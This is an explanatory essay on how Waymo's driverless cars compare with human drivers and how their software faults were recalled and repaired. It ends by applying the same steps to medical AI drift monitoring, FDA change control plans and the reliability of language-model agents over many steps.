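On 19 January 2025, a car ran into the back of a Waymo stopped at a red light in San Francisco, in a six-car pile-up that killed one person, according to a summary on SegmentFault, a site for programmers. On 14 September 2025, in Tempe, a motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian, and another driver then ran over the motorcyclist and fled (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona*, 2025). Waymo supplied the account of its car's movements in both that story and the federal filing reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane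 (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. A rough calculation supports that. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than RAND's figure partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in two known ones by the end of June 2026. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the record is encouraging but not conclusive.

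### Objections to the comparison

Critics point out that most of the data come from Waymo. Federal rules require Waymo to report crashes, and NHTSA can act against a company that leaves them out, but Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily. An error in the mileage would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If Waymo had driven half as far as it says, its rate in the IIHS study would still be 37% below the human rate.

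The written descriptions of crashes are weaker evidence. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read the descriptions that companies send to NHTSA. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached the same conclusion from the text in only 7 of them. The IIHS researchers also relied on these descriptions to judge who hit whom and whether people would have called the police. They may have read more carefully than the model, but they couldn't recover details that a company had left out.

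Insurance claims offer a partial check, because they come from people who want compensation. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent either.

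Another objection is that Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive. Both comparisons exclude freeways, and Waymo's is weighted by district, which partly addresses this. But in the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower roads should be milder. Waymo can also suspend service in a storm, while many people still have to drive. On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for people, so the fleet wasn't simply avoiding difficult hours.

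Empty cars make injury comparisons too favorable to driverless cars. A driverless taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, and 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang found that 28% of the driverless crashes in one comparison involved an injury, compared with 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars. For driverless cars with people inside, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference, though Jang notes that trips with passengers may also differ in route and time.

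Waymo replies that its measure includes injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags go off whether or not the car is occupied. The airbag point is convincing, because the reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is also 82%. The IIHS figure of 68% also includes crashes without injuries. Empty cars may make the reduction in injuries look larger than it is, but they can't account for most of the difference in crash rates.

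Crash statistics also leave out near-misses and traffic violations. A car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything usually won't appear in a crash count. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo's cars have passed stopped school buses without any reported collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. If one such pass in 1,000 hit a child, there would be a 97% chance that the crash data for 30 passes would include no collisions.

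This objection is right, and driving more miles won't fully resolve it, because a rare but serious danger can go undetected for a long time. Waymo releases video of near-misses, but Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* describes clips that the company chose, in which the car avoided someone. A useful record would include the near-misses that the car caused.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) objects that San Francisco's streets haven't become safer. The city recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, and deaths rose from 26 to 27. These numbers are poor evidence about Waymo because its fleet is too small to affect them much. In 2024 Waymo drove 13.5 million miles in the area, while people drove about 10.5 billion on surface streets there. Even if Waymo's cars never crashed, the regional total would change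 by only around 0.1%. Waymo's share of driving is higher within the city, but still small.

Streetsblog's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that average human driving is too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than human drivers doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe". Britain's careful-driver standard is stricter, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so a crash rate for careful drivers is hard to calculate.

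### Other operators

The IIHS researchers found 50 crashes involving Cruise's cars that people would or might have reported to the police, 10 involving Zoox's and 10 involving other companies'. These counts can't show which company is safest because the companies don't publish the mileage needed to compare them. Ten crashes in 1 million miles would be a much worse record than ten in 20 million. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says the missing mileage makes it impossible to know how common these companies' crashes are.

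Jang compared the kinds of crashes that automated cars and people have, which doesn't require mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. Excluding Waymo, the driverless ratio was about one to seven, but there were so few crashes that the true ratio could be nearly one to two. These ratios describe the mix of crashes, not how many there are, so a fleet that braked abruptly and got hit from behind twice as often would have a better ratio despite crashing more.

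The companies also fill in the federal forms differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo gives the operator type as "none", while Cruise gave it as remote. A researcher who searched only for "none" in the 2021–2024 data would find 455 Waymo crashes and 1 from all other companies. Counts of towed cars are also misleading, because companies collect any automated car that can't resume driving by itself. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was.

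Tesla's robotaxis are the hardest to assess. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, after the IIHS study period, at first with an employee in each car who could intervene. Electrek counted 14 crashes in federal filings by mid-January 2026 and estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles. That is 17.5 crashes per million miles, but this rate isn't comparable to the human figure of about 4 because many of the crashes were minor. If people would have reported 22% of them, as in the IIHS sample, the comparable count is about three, or 3.8 per million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be between about 0.8 and 11. Tesla had kept its descriptions of the crashes confidential, so outsiders couldn't check which ones were serious. These early figures don't show whether Tesla's robotaxis are safer or more dangerous than human drivers, and they provide little evidence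 about the cars it runs without an employee on board.

### The Santa Monica collision

Researchers can also compare a driverless car with a human driver in a single crash by simulating what a person would have done. Waymo did this after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off hours. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

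Waymo said at the time that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's fast response probably spared the child a worse injury.

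The whole difference could come from a small advantage in reaction time. If a car brakes at b from speed v₀ over a distance d, its speed at impact v satisfies

v² = v₀² − 2bd.

A car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, travels 3.6 metres while slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph, and 1.3 metres while slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph. At 17 mph, it covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds, so a driver who started braking 0.3 seconds later would have hit the child at 14 mph.

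But in the comparison, the modelled driver starts at the same speed as the car. Suppose the Waymo reacted in 0.3 seconds and a person would need 0.6. The child would then have appeared about 5.9 metres ahead. A person who had slowed to 12 mph because of the school would stop in about 5.3 metres and miss the child, despite reacting more slowly. These reaction times are invented, but the example shows how much the starting speed can matter.

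NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It is also examining how the car is meant to behave in school zones. The NTSB is investigating too. Neither agency appears to have published findings by early December 2026.

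## Finding and correcting faults after release

Some faults appear only after release, and updates introduce others into software that used to work. Engineers can't tell from an average crash rate, however low, which faults they still need to repair. Waymo's recall filings give dates and causes for several faults, including two kinds of mistake that continued after the company installed a remedy.

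### The correction cycle

Finding and correcting faults after release starts with monitoring cars on the road. The triggers that save clips for training can also record possible faults, but they miss mistakes that nothing in the car reacted to. Reports from passengers, police, schools and journalists can catch some of these mistakes, although these people see only a small part of the driving.

Staff then triage the reports, sorting them by how often a problem occurs and how much harm it could do. Random variation makes small increases hard to spot. Suppose a fleet normally averages one event of a certain kind a week, and an update raises the average to three. If the company investigates whenever it sees four or more in a week, it will open a needless investigation about once a year and take about three weeks on average to notice the bad update. A lower threshold would catch the update sooner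 but cause more needless investigations.

To find the root cause, engineers replay the recording in a simulator with both the old and new software, and swap one component at a time until the behaviour changes. This can take weeks. Meanwhile, the company can impose a limit, such as keeping the cars off freeways.

After engineers change the software, they run regression tests to check that it still does everything the old version did correctly. A drop in the total number of failures can hide new ones. For example, if failures fall from 100 to 60 across 10,000 recorded scenarios, the new version may have fixed 70 scenarios and broken 30 others. Somebody should examine those 30 before release.

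In a staged rollout, a few cars get the update first. This limits the damage from a bad update, but it reveals only fairly common faults. If a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and 5% of its cars have the update, those cars cover 100,000 miles in the first week. A fault that occurs once in a million miles has about a 10% chance of appearing that week, compared with 86% if every car had the update. When the update is a repair, a slow rollout also leaves the old fault in the other cars for longer.

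Finally, the company has to check that the repair worked. If its cars used to fail at 1 in 100 stopped school buses, then by the rule of three it needs about 300 encounters without a failure to be 95% confident of an improvement.

### US recall and reporting duties

A US company can change its driving software without asking NHTSA first. Once it decides that the software has a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days, describe the defect and the remedy, inform owners and provide the remedy free of charge. A recall is "voluntary" if the company files it before NHTSA orders it to, but the company still can't legally ignore a defect it knows about.

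Waymo's Safety Board, for example, decided on the construction-zone recall on 8 June 2026, and NHTSA's acknowledgement letter dates the company's report to 12 June. If the remedy isn't ready, the company has to describe it later in an amended report, as NHTSA reminded Waymo after the flood recall. Waymo owns all of its cars, so it has no outside owners to inform and can update every car itself. (Tesla left part of its Autopilot remedy for owners to switch on.)

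With software, the filing often comes after the repair.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit thin barriers | Complete |
| School buses (25E084) | December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a bus was still showing its stop signals | Complete |
| Construction zones (26E035) | June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway zones at speed | Rollout about to start |
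| Closed lanes (26E086) | November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | In development |
| Hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | Didn't stay stopped for an officer | Complete |

NHTSA's Standing General Order separately requires companies to report crashes. Since June 2025, they have had five days to report an automated car's crash if the crash involves a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist. They report other crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

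The order doesn't cover violations without a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo's school-bus problem because of a media report, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Once an investigation is open, the agency can demand records of incidents without a crash, but somebody has to notice the problem first. California closed part of this gap in July 2026, when police there became able to send a company a notice if one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law.

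### Unrecognised barriers

Waymo's May 2025 recall covered collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. The company knew of 16 such collisions from 2022 to 2024, none of which hurt anyone. A chain across a car park entrance fills few pixels in a camera image and reflects few laser pulses, and the road is visible behind it. Waymo had updated the software in all the affected cars by the end of December 2024, more than four months before it filed the recall.

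No later recall in the table concerns gates, so this repair may have worked. But NHTSA raised the damage threshold for crash reports a month after the recall, so a light bump against a chain may no longer appear in public data.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, is extended. On an undivided road, the rule usually applies to traffic in both directions because children may cross in front of the bus.

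Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, describes how the two features combined to send cars past school buses that were still showing their signals. After a car stopped or began to stop for a school bus, the new prediction method could cause the software to classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to get out of the way.

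The fault came from combining the existing feature for priority vehicles with a new prediction method that may well have been better in most situations. An engineer who tested each one separately could have missed the fault, which is why regression tests have to cover the whole system.

In Atlanta on 22 September, for example, a Waymo with no safety operator came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped bus. It paused, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm on the other side.

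Waymo says that the first event it traced to the fault happened the same day and that its own field monitoring found it. In October, its engineers found the cause while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October, an internal Field Safety Committee approved a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule, which Waymo installed in stages between 5 and 17 November. In early December, the company's Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses, and decided on a recall. The remedy stops the car from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

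The last car was updated eight weeks after the first known event, which is fast for a vehicle recall. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. The last citation was on 14 November, during the rollout, but the filing doesn't specify whether that car already had the update.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the Austin school district asked Waymo to temporarily stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and that the company refused because it thought the update was sufficient. Waymo would have lost some trips by pausing for a few hours on school days, but the pause would have protected children while the company checked whether the update worked. Given what happened next, the district's request looks reasonable.

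### Incidents after the school-bus update

The Austin district listed 19 incidents in a November 2025 letter, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district told NHTSA that five incidents had happened that month after Waymo said it had updated the software. In one recorded case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Some of these cars may not have had the update yet, because the rollout lasted until 17 November.

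Education Week (2026) reported in January that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. Waymo blamed software released in August. If any of the nine happened before then, the software's new prediction method can't have caused those violations.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that stopped correctly for a school bus in the opposite lanes. The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. The November update changed how the car ranked two goals, so it could hardly have prevented a person's wrong answer.

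Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. This somewhat supports Waymo's argument that its cars handle school buses better than people do. But a fleet that makes the same mistake repeatedly is easier to correct than thousands of separate drivers, so it's fair to expect more of it.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency will assess whether Waymo's update was an adequate remedy and what caused the incidents that followed it. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025.

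This doesn't prove that the update failed, because the period after it is much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November, and the query began almost a year later. At a steady 2 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven 18 million miles in the first period and about 100 million in the second. With invented counts of 40 incidents before and 60 after,

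rate before = 40/18 ≈ 2.2 per million miles, and rate after = 60/100 = 0.6 per million miles.

Most incidents would have come after the update, even though the rate would have fallen by 73%. Miles are also a poor measure here, since few school buses run in summer. The number of stopped buses the cars encountered would be a much better measure.

The public can't do this calculation with real figures. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total count is hidden. It also reports Waymo's statement that the company has had no citations since March. This is mildly encouraging because the period includes several months of school, but a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December.

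### Freeway construction zones

The fault behind the construction-zone recall is probably older. The affected software goes back to March 2022, and Waymo doesn't blame a particular update. The fault matters only on freeways, so it could go unnoticed while the cars mostly drove on city streets.

NHTSA's amended version of the recall filing, dated 2 July 2026, lists 13 entries into closed zones: one in Phoenix on 11 April, five more there on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. After the Phoenix entries, in which the cars drove past ramp-closure signs, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures.

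A month later, the Bay Area cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Some may not have recognised the construction zone. Waymo also says the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A car that treats a slow lorry as a serious danger and a line of cones as a minor one may steer through the cones to avoid the lorry. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who posted that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police.

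The cars share their software and the seven entries happened on one day, which suggests that the entries weren't independent. Similarly, in December 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other, which led to the company's first recall. So the thirteen entries on three dates may reflect only a few badly handled closures.

A company can also use this pattern to limit the damage. If a car enters a closure every ten minutes and staff can block that stretch of road for the whole fleet within 15 minutes of the first entry, two cars will enter instead of seven. This works only if staff learn about the first entry quickly.

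Waymo pulled its cars off freeways again on 19 May. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo installed new software between 16 and 29 June. The update helped the cars recognize construction zones, gave these zones higher priority, and made the cars slow down if they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

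Slowing down at signs of a possible hazard is the most general of these changes, because it reduces the harm when the car can't identify what is ahead. But the car slows only if it detects such a sign, so it will keep its speed if it misses a closure entirely.

Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the service returned on 29 July, so the first month probably didn't include ordinary passengers.

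### The second freeway shutdown

Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and another three on 9 November. These figures come from the company's next recall filing, 26E086, as described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and the eight presumably include them. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers slow all the lanes behind them. It moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. There were no cones or signs, so the car had to detect the closure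 from the patrol vehicles' movements.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the ban six days later. The department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The ban covers driverless testing as well as the passenger service (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

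Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It called the events "largely isolated incidents", as Potter reports, and continued to test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. "Isolated" is hard to accept when 24 closed-lane entries led to two recalls in six months, though each closure may have been unusual in some way.

Reports disagree about the size of the November recalls. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each, covering both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871. The June recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars, had the same number, so somebody probably copied the older figure and 4,488 is more likely to be right.

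Waymo's only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. Passengers still couldn't take freeway trips on 30 November, and the company does not appear to have resumed them by early December.

### Police hand signals

The other November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car apparently stopped following the instruction when it could no longer detect the officer, whereas a human driver knows that an order to stop still applies when a passing van blocks the view.

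Uber's test car in Tempe had a related weakness, because its software discarded the record of a pedestrian's past movement whenever it reclassified her. In both cases, the car did not keep information it needed. Waymo finished this update on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall.

A self-driving car that discards a traffic officer's instruction too soon may drive into a junction while the officer is still holding it back, and one that keeps the instruction too long may block traffic after the officer has left. Engineers can check for both faults by replaying recordings in which another vehicle hides the officer for different lengths of time.

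### Do the repairs generalise?

Waymo's defenders can point out that it found the school-bus fault within weeks, updated about 3,000 cars in less than two weeks, and reported no injuries from incidents involving gates, school buses or closed lanes. Its overall injury crash rate is also far below its benchmark for human drivers. Critics can reply that cars kept passing school buses after one update and entering closed lanes after another. They can argue from this that Waymo fixes the cases it has seen but not similar ones.

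As with the school-bus passes in the crash data, a few dozen events without a collision are weak evidence of safety. If each of the 24 closed-lane entries had a 12% chance of ending in a collision, all 24 would still have avoided one about 5% of the time. The cars entered in groups, so the record is less informative than 24 separate events would be. The hand-signal recall followed a collision, so Waymo hasn't caught every fault before a collision occurred.

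The critics' evidence is also incomplete, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures its cars passed correctly. Suppose the cars met 10,000 closures in April and May and entered 13 of them. If they met 30,000 in October and November and entered 11, the failure rate fell by 72%, but if they met only 3,000, it nearly tripled. Waymo may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn, which would have exposed its cars to more closures.

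Some of the later incidents also had new causes. A remote assistant giving a wrong answer is a different fault from a car's software judging that the car is in the way, and a moving police roadblock is a different situation from a construction zone. Waymo could therefore argue that each repair fixed the fault it was meant to fix, but a child crossing the road is in the same danger whatever made the car drive on. If one cause accounts for 60% of the times that cars pass stopped buses, repairing it perfectly still leaves the other 40%.

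Some of Waymo's repairs seem narrow. Part of the June update improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. That condition may not have applied on Interstate 280, where patrol vehicles were slowing traffic on an open freeway.

A broader repair would address the dangerous action itself. For instance, a separate checker could hold the car in place whenever it detected an extended stop arm, overriding the planner and any remote assistant. The car would sometimes get stuck behind a bus with a broken stop arm, and the checker would work only if it detected the arm. But the checker would have guarded against both the conflict between features in 2025 and, if the cameras had a clear view, the wrong answer in January.

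The critics currently have the better case on closed lanes. Waymo designed the June remedy to help its cars recognize construction zones in general, but cars were entering closed lanes again about three months later. The evidence on school buses is inconclusive. The first update probably corrected the conflict it targeted, because Waymo had identified a specific mechanism, but that doesn't show how often cars pass buses for other reasons.

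Waymo could help decide between the two views by publishing three kinds of data: the number of stopped school buses and closed lanes that its cars encountered each month, the number of failures for each software version, and the cause of every failure after a remedy. If the old cause recurred, that would mean the repair had failed, whereas if new causes kept appearing, that would mean the repairs were too narrow.

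The third is a test on closures that Waymo's engineers had never seen. An outside body could build a few dozen unfamiliar layouts of cones, signs, parked lorries and patrol vehicles on a closed track, then run the software from before and after the update. If the new version did better only on copies of the reported incidents, the repair would not have generalised, but improvement on the unfamiliar layouts as well would give the defenders a much stronger argument.

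California could ask for all of this before it reopens the freeways. Potter reports that the department first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has given no timeline. To show a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, the cars would have to handle 3,000 closures without a failure, which would take Waymo's test drivers two months at 50 closures a day.

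## The same steps for medical AI and language-model agents

Hospitals and software companies can follow much the same steps as carmakers. The steps suit medical AI fairly well, because its makers already have to declare what a product is for. They suit language-model agents less well, because nobody can list everything people will ask these agents to do.

### Intended use and the Epic sepsis model

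The maker of a medical AI product declares the product's intended use to the regulator, along with the disease and patients it covers. This declaration serves the same purpose as a self-driving car's operational design domain, but it limits operating conditions less strictly. A taxi company can keep its self-driving cars on mapped streets, whereas a hospital can admit sicker patients or replace its laboratory machines and still be using the product as intended.

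Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 76% to 83% from three sites. (Here AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't.) Researchers in Michigan then checked 38,455 hospital stays and got 63%, as they reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. About 6.6% of the stays involved sepsis. At the alert threshold, the model caught 33% of those cases and wrongly flagged 17% of the others, so the share of alerts that were right was

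0.066 × 0.33 / (0.066 × 0.33 + 0.934 × 0.17) ≈ 12%.

Some of the fall came from differences in how the model was evaluated, not from the move to a new hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after treatment had begun. The model also used antibiotics as an input, a shortcut that lets it "predict" sepsis a doctor already suspects.

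A comparison across one network of nine hospitals is better evidence that location matters. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUROCs from 54% to 72% for the same sepsis model in those hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

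In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after each had tuned the new version and switched it on. The old version ran silently alongside it. For each health system, the researchers found the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

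| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every hospital, but one hospital can't copy another's settings. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee more useful alerts either. MetroHealth has the best AUROC but a smaller share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

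The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases met the criteria before it could produce one. It therefore caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients probably already had sepsis when they arrived, so a prediction would have added little for them. The study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

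In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model. Waymo can update its whole fleet, but each hospital decides when to replace a weak model.

### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a gradual change in a model's inputs, or in what they mean, after release. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists changes in how common a disease is, new treatment guidelines and new laboratory hardware among its causes.

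It may take years to discover that a medical AI missed a cancer, whereas a car entering a closed lane is a visible failure. *TRIAGE* therefore recommends watching indirect signs, such as the distribution of predicted risks, and rechecking accuracy once outcomes are known. It recommends doing this for each group of patients, because a steady average can hide a decline in one group.

Some monitoring systems use a CUSUM chart, which adds up small departures from normal, as *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes. Each week the program computes

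S_new = max(0, S_old + z − k),

where z is that week's departure from the usual value in standard deviations, and k is a small allowance for chance. It raises an alarm when S passes a limit h. Suppose k is 0.5, h is 4, and a new laboratory machine raises the share of flagged patients by 1.5 standard deviations. S then grows by about 1 a week, and the alarm comes after about five weeks. Waiting for a single week three standard deviations above normal would take about 15 weeks.

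An alarm of this kind detects change, which doesn't necessarily mean the model has got worse. A flu season, for example, would also set it off. The alarm can also miss a concept shift, because the same inputs produce the same scores even when the correct answers for them have changed.

Monitoring gets harder when no clinician checks the output. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that hospitals can no longer do their usual audits of disagreements between readers, and suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the images the AI called normal. If the AI wrongly cleared 1 image in 1,000, radiologists would need to re-read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Reports of harm are a poor substitute because, as *AEGIS* (2026) notes, a gradual decline in performance isn't a reportable event in the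 US.

### Change control plans

A hospital that detects a decline in a model's performance can recalibrate the model, restrict its use or withdraw it, but the maker may not be free to release a better version. Unlike US carmakers, medical device makers must generally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for significant changes, and most lock their models after authorisation.

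A predetermined change control plan allows the maker of a device to make some changes without a new submission to the FDA. The maker writes the plan before authorisation, and the FDA reviews it with the device. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, describes three parts: the planned modifications, the methods and pass marks for testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

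The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, provided that accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go straight into use. A version for a different dose of the drug needs a new submission, because the plan doesn't cover it.

The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, have updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), the new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original on patients whose data it hadn't trained on. The main strength of these plans is that the targets are set in advance.

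Few makers of AI devices use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The FDA finished its guidance only in December 2024, which may partly explain the low number. The plans also cover only changes that the maker foresaw, a limitation that *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) also raises about a European proposal to introduce them. They therefore suit routine retraining much better than the repair of an unexpected fault.

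### Agents and errors over many steps

A language-model agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code. Its inputs have no stated limits. A user can type anything, and the agent also reads web pages and emails that strangers wrote.

A developer can still limit what the agent does. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) describe autonomy partly by the scope of a system's actions and its authority to commit to them. They would expand that autonomy only when the operator has a measurable warning signal, a planned response and a named person to take over. An agent that can read a customer's account but can't issue refunds may still misunderstand a strange request, but it can't lose money by granting a refund. So it is easier to limit the harm an agent can do than to hold it to a standard of performance on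 every possible request.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent and nothing repairs them, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right. If it instead noticed and repaired 80% of its errors, its effective error rate would fall to 0.2% per step and it would complete 82% of the tasks.

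The 37% is an illustration rather than a forecast, because real errors aren't independent. If they all fell in the hardest 1% of tasks, the agent would complete the other 99%. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor early error can cascade into high-impact actions. Even after a task has failed, further errors can add to the damage.

### Repeated runs, rewording and broken tools

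An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined 22 models that had each tried 108 tasks three times. In 22% of the combinations of model and task (515 of 2,376), the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

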